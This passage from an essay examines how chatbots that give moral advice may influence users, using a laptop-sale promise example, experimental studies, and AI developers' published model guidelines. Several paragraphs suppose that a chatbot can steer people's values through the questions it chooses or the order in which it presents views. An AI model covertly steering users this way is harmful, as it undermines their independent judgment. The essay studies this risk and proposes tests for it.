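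Questions can also steer people. "How would your uncle feel?" and "What could you do with the extra $100?" are both fair questions, but a chatbot that always asked the first would push people towards keeping promises. This steering might be harder to notice than a recommendation, because users would feel that they had reached the conclusion themselves. Rahman and colleagues found that people's values shifted briefly after conversations with chatbots that recommended nothing, which suggests that this could happen. Those chatbots were not full Socratic assistants, so the result justifies testing the design but not abandoning it.

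A fair test of Socratic questioning would randomly assign people to consider a moral case with an AI that recommends an answer, an AI that only asks questions, or no AI. They would then judge a changed version of the case and explain their answer. If Socratic questioning works, the people who were asked questions should do better on both tasks, even if their verdicts on the original case are no different from the other groups'. The test should also count how many people give up, because someone who wants a quick answer can easily get one from another chatbot.

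### Several views, and one's own view first

Presenting several views can help people notice what a single answer leaves out. Readers who compared pairs of answers noticed political slant in most models, and the seller might notice that only one of two replies mentions the uncle's plans. But somebody has to choose which views to include, and when one side is clearly better, presenting both can make the worse one look respectable.

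The order in which people see recommendations may matter as well. The cadets in Tossell and colleagues' study often changed their answer again after the second recommendation. Seeing the two side by side might have helped them compare the arguments, but they never did. Order could still matter when a chatbot gives both sides in one reply, because one side has to come last.

Writing down one's own view before reading advice makes any later change visible, but it doesn't seem to prevent the change. In Landes and colleagues' first study, where people read the advice before answering, those given opposite recommendations ended up about 13 points apart. In the second, where people answered first, the shifts in the two directions add up to a gap of 24 to 29 points. This counts against the idea that answering first gives strong protection, but it doesn't show that answering first makes people easier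 to influence, because the second study used fewer dilemmas and presented the advisor differently.

The record could still be useful afterwards. A seller who wrote "keep it, because he's counting on me" and now wants to sell can check whether that reason still holds. If it came out in the chat that the uncle has another laptop, the change makes sense. If nothing has undercut the reason, the seller may have lost sight of it. This works only if people write down their reasons as well as their verdicts, and it could make some of them cling to a first answer that was wrong.

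### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the new Spec's five core values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

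OpenAI's Model Spec also covers cases where someone's immediate wish may differ from what they would want after thinking about it, such as sending an angry email they might regret (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model can raise considerations like this and help the person reflect. But it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made, because that would mean "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

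In the laptop case, this would seem to allow a chatbot to mention that the uncle is relying on the promise, but not to assume that the seller will eventually decide to keep it. A seller who wants a verdict can probably still get one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should generally approach questions objectively but can take a side when asked.

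OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains this restraint by saying that if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But OpenAI still sets the limits within which users choose, much as the experts do in Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal. It also decides which considerations are worth raising, and in a close case that alone may change what the user decides.

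Mowshowitz criticises the new Spec because many of its examples have answers that are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious gap for moral advice. Most people would agree that a model should warn someone about to send an angry email that they will probably regret it. It is harder to say how strongly the model should argue for keeping a promise when the user has already heard the argument and disagrees.

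In the January 2026 version of its constitution for general-access Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. One reason it gives is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

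The constitution allows some reliance, comparing Claude to a good doctor or an encyclopedia. People can reasonably trust such sources without checking everything, as long as the source is reliable and their trust changes with its reliability. Both conditions are hard to meet for moral advice. Its reliability is hard to measure, and in Landes and colleagues' experiment, an advisor's terrible record made no detectable difference to how much people followed its advice.

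These documents set out what the companies want their models to do, but don't show how the models affect users. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin reports. A model that followed it perfectly might still change people's values without recommending anything. OpenAI and Anthropic can study these effects more easily than most researchers. With users' consent, they could randomly assign people to versions of a model that give verdicts or ask questions, then check months later whether those people can explain their decisions and handle a case they never discussed with it.
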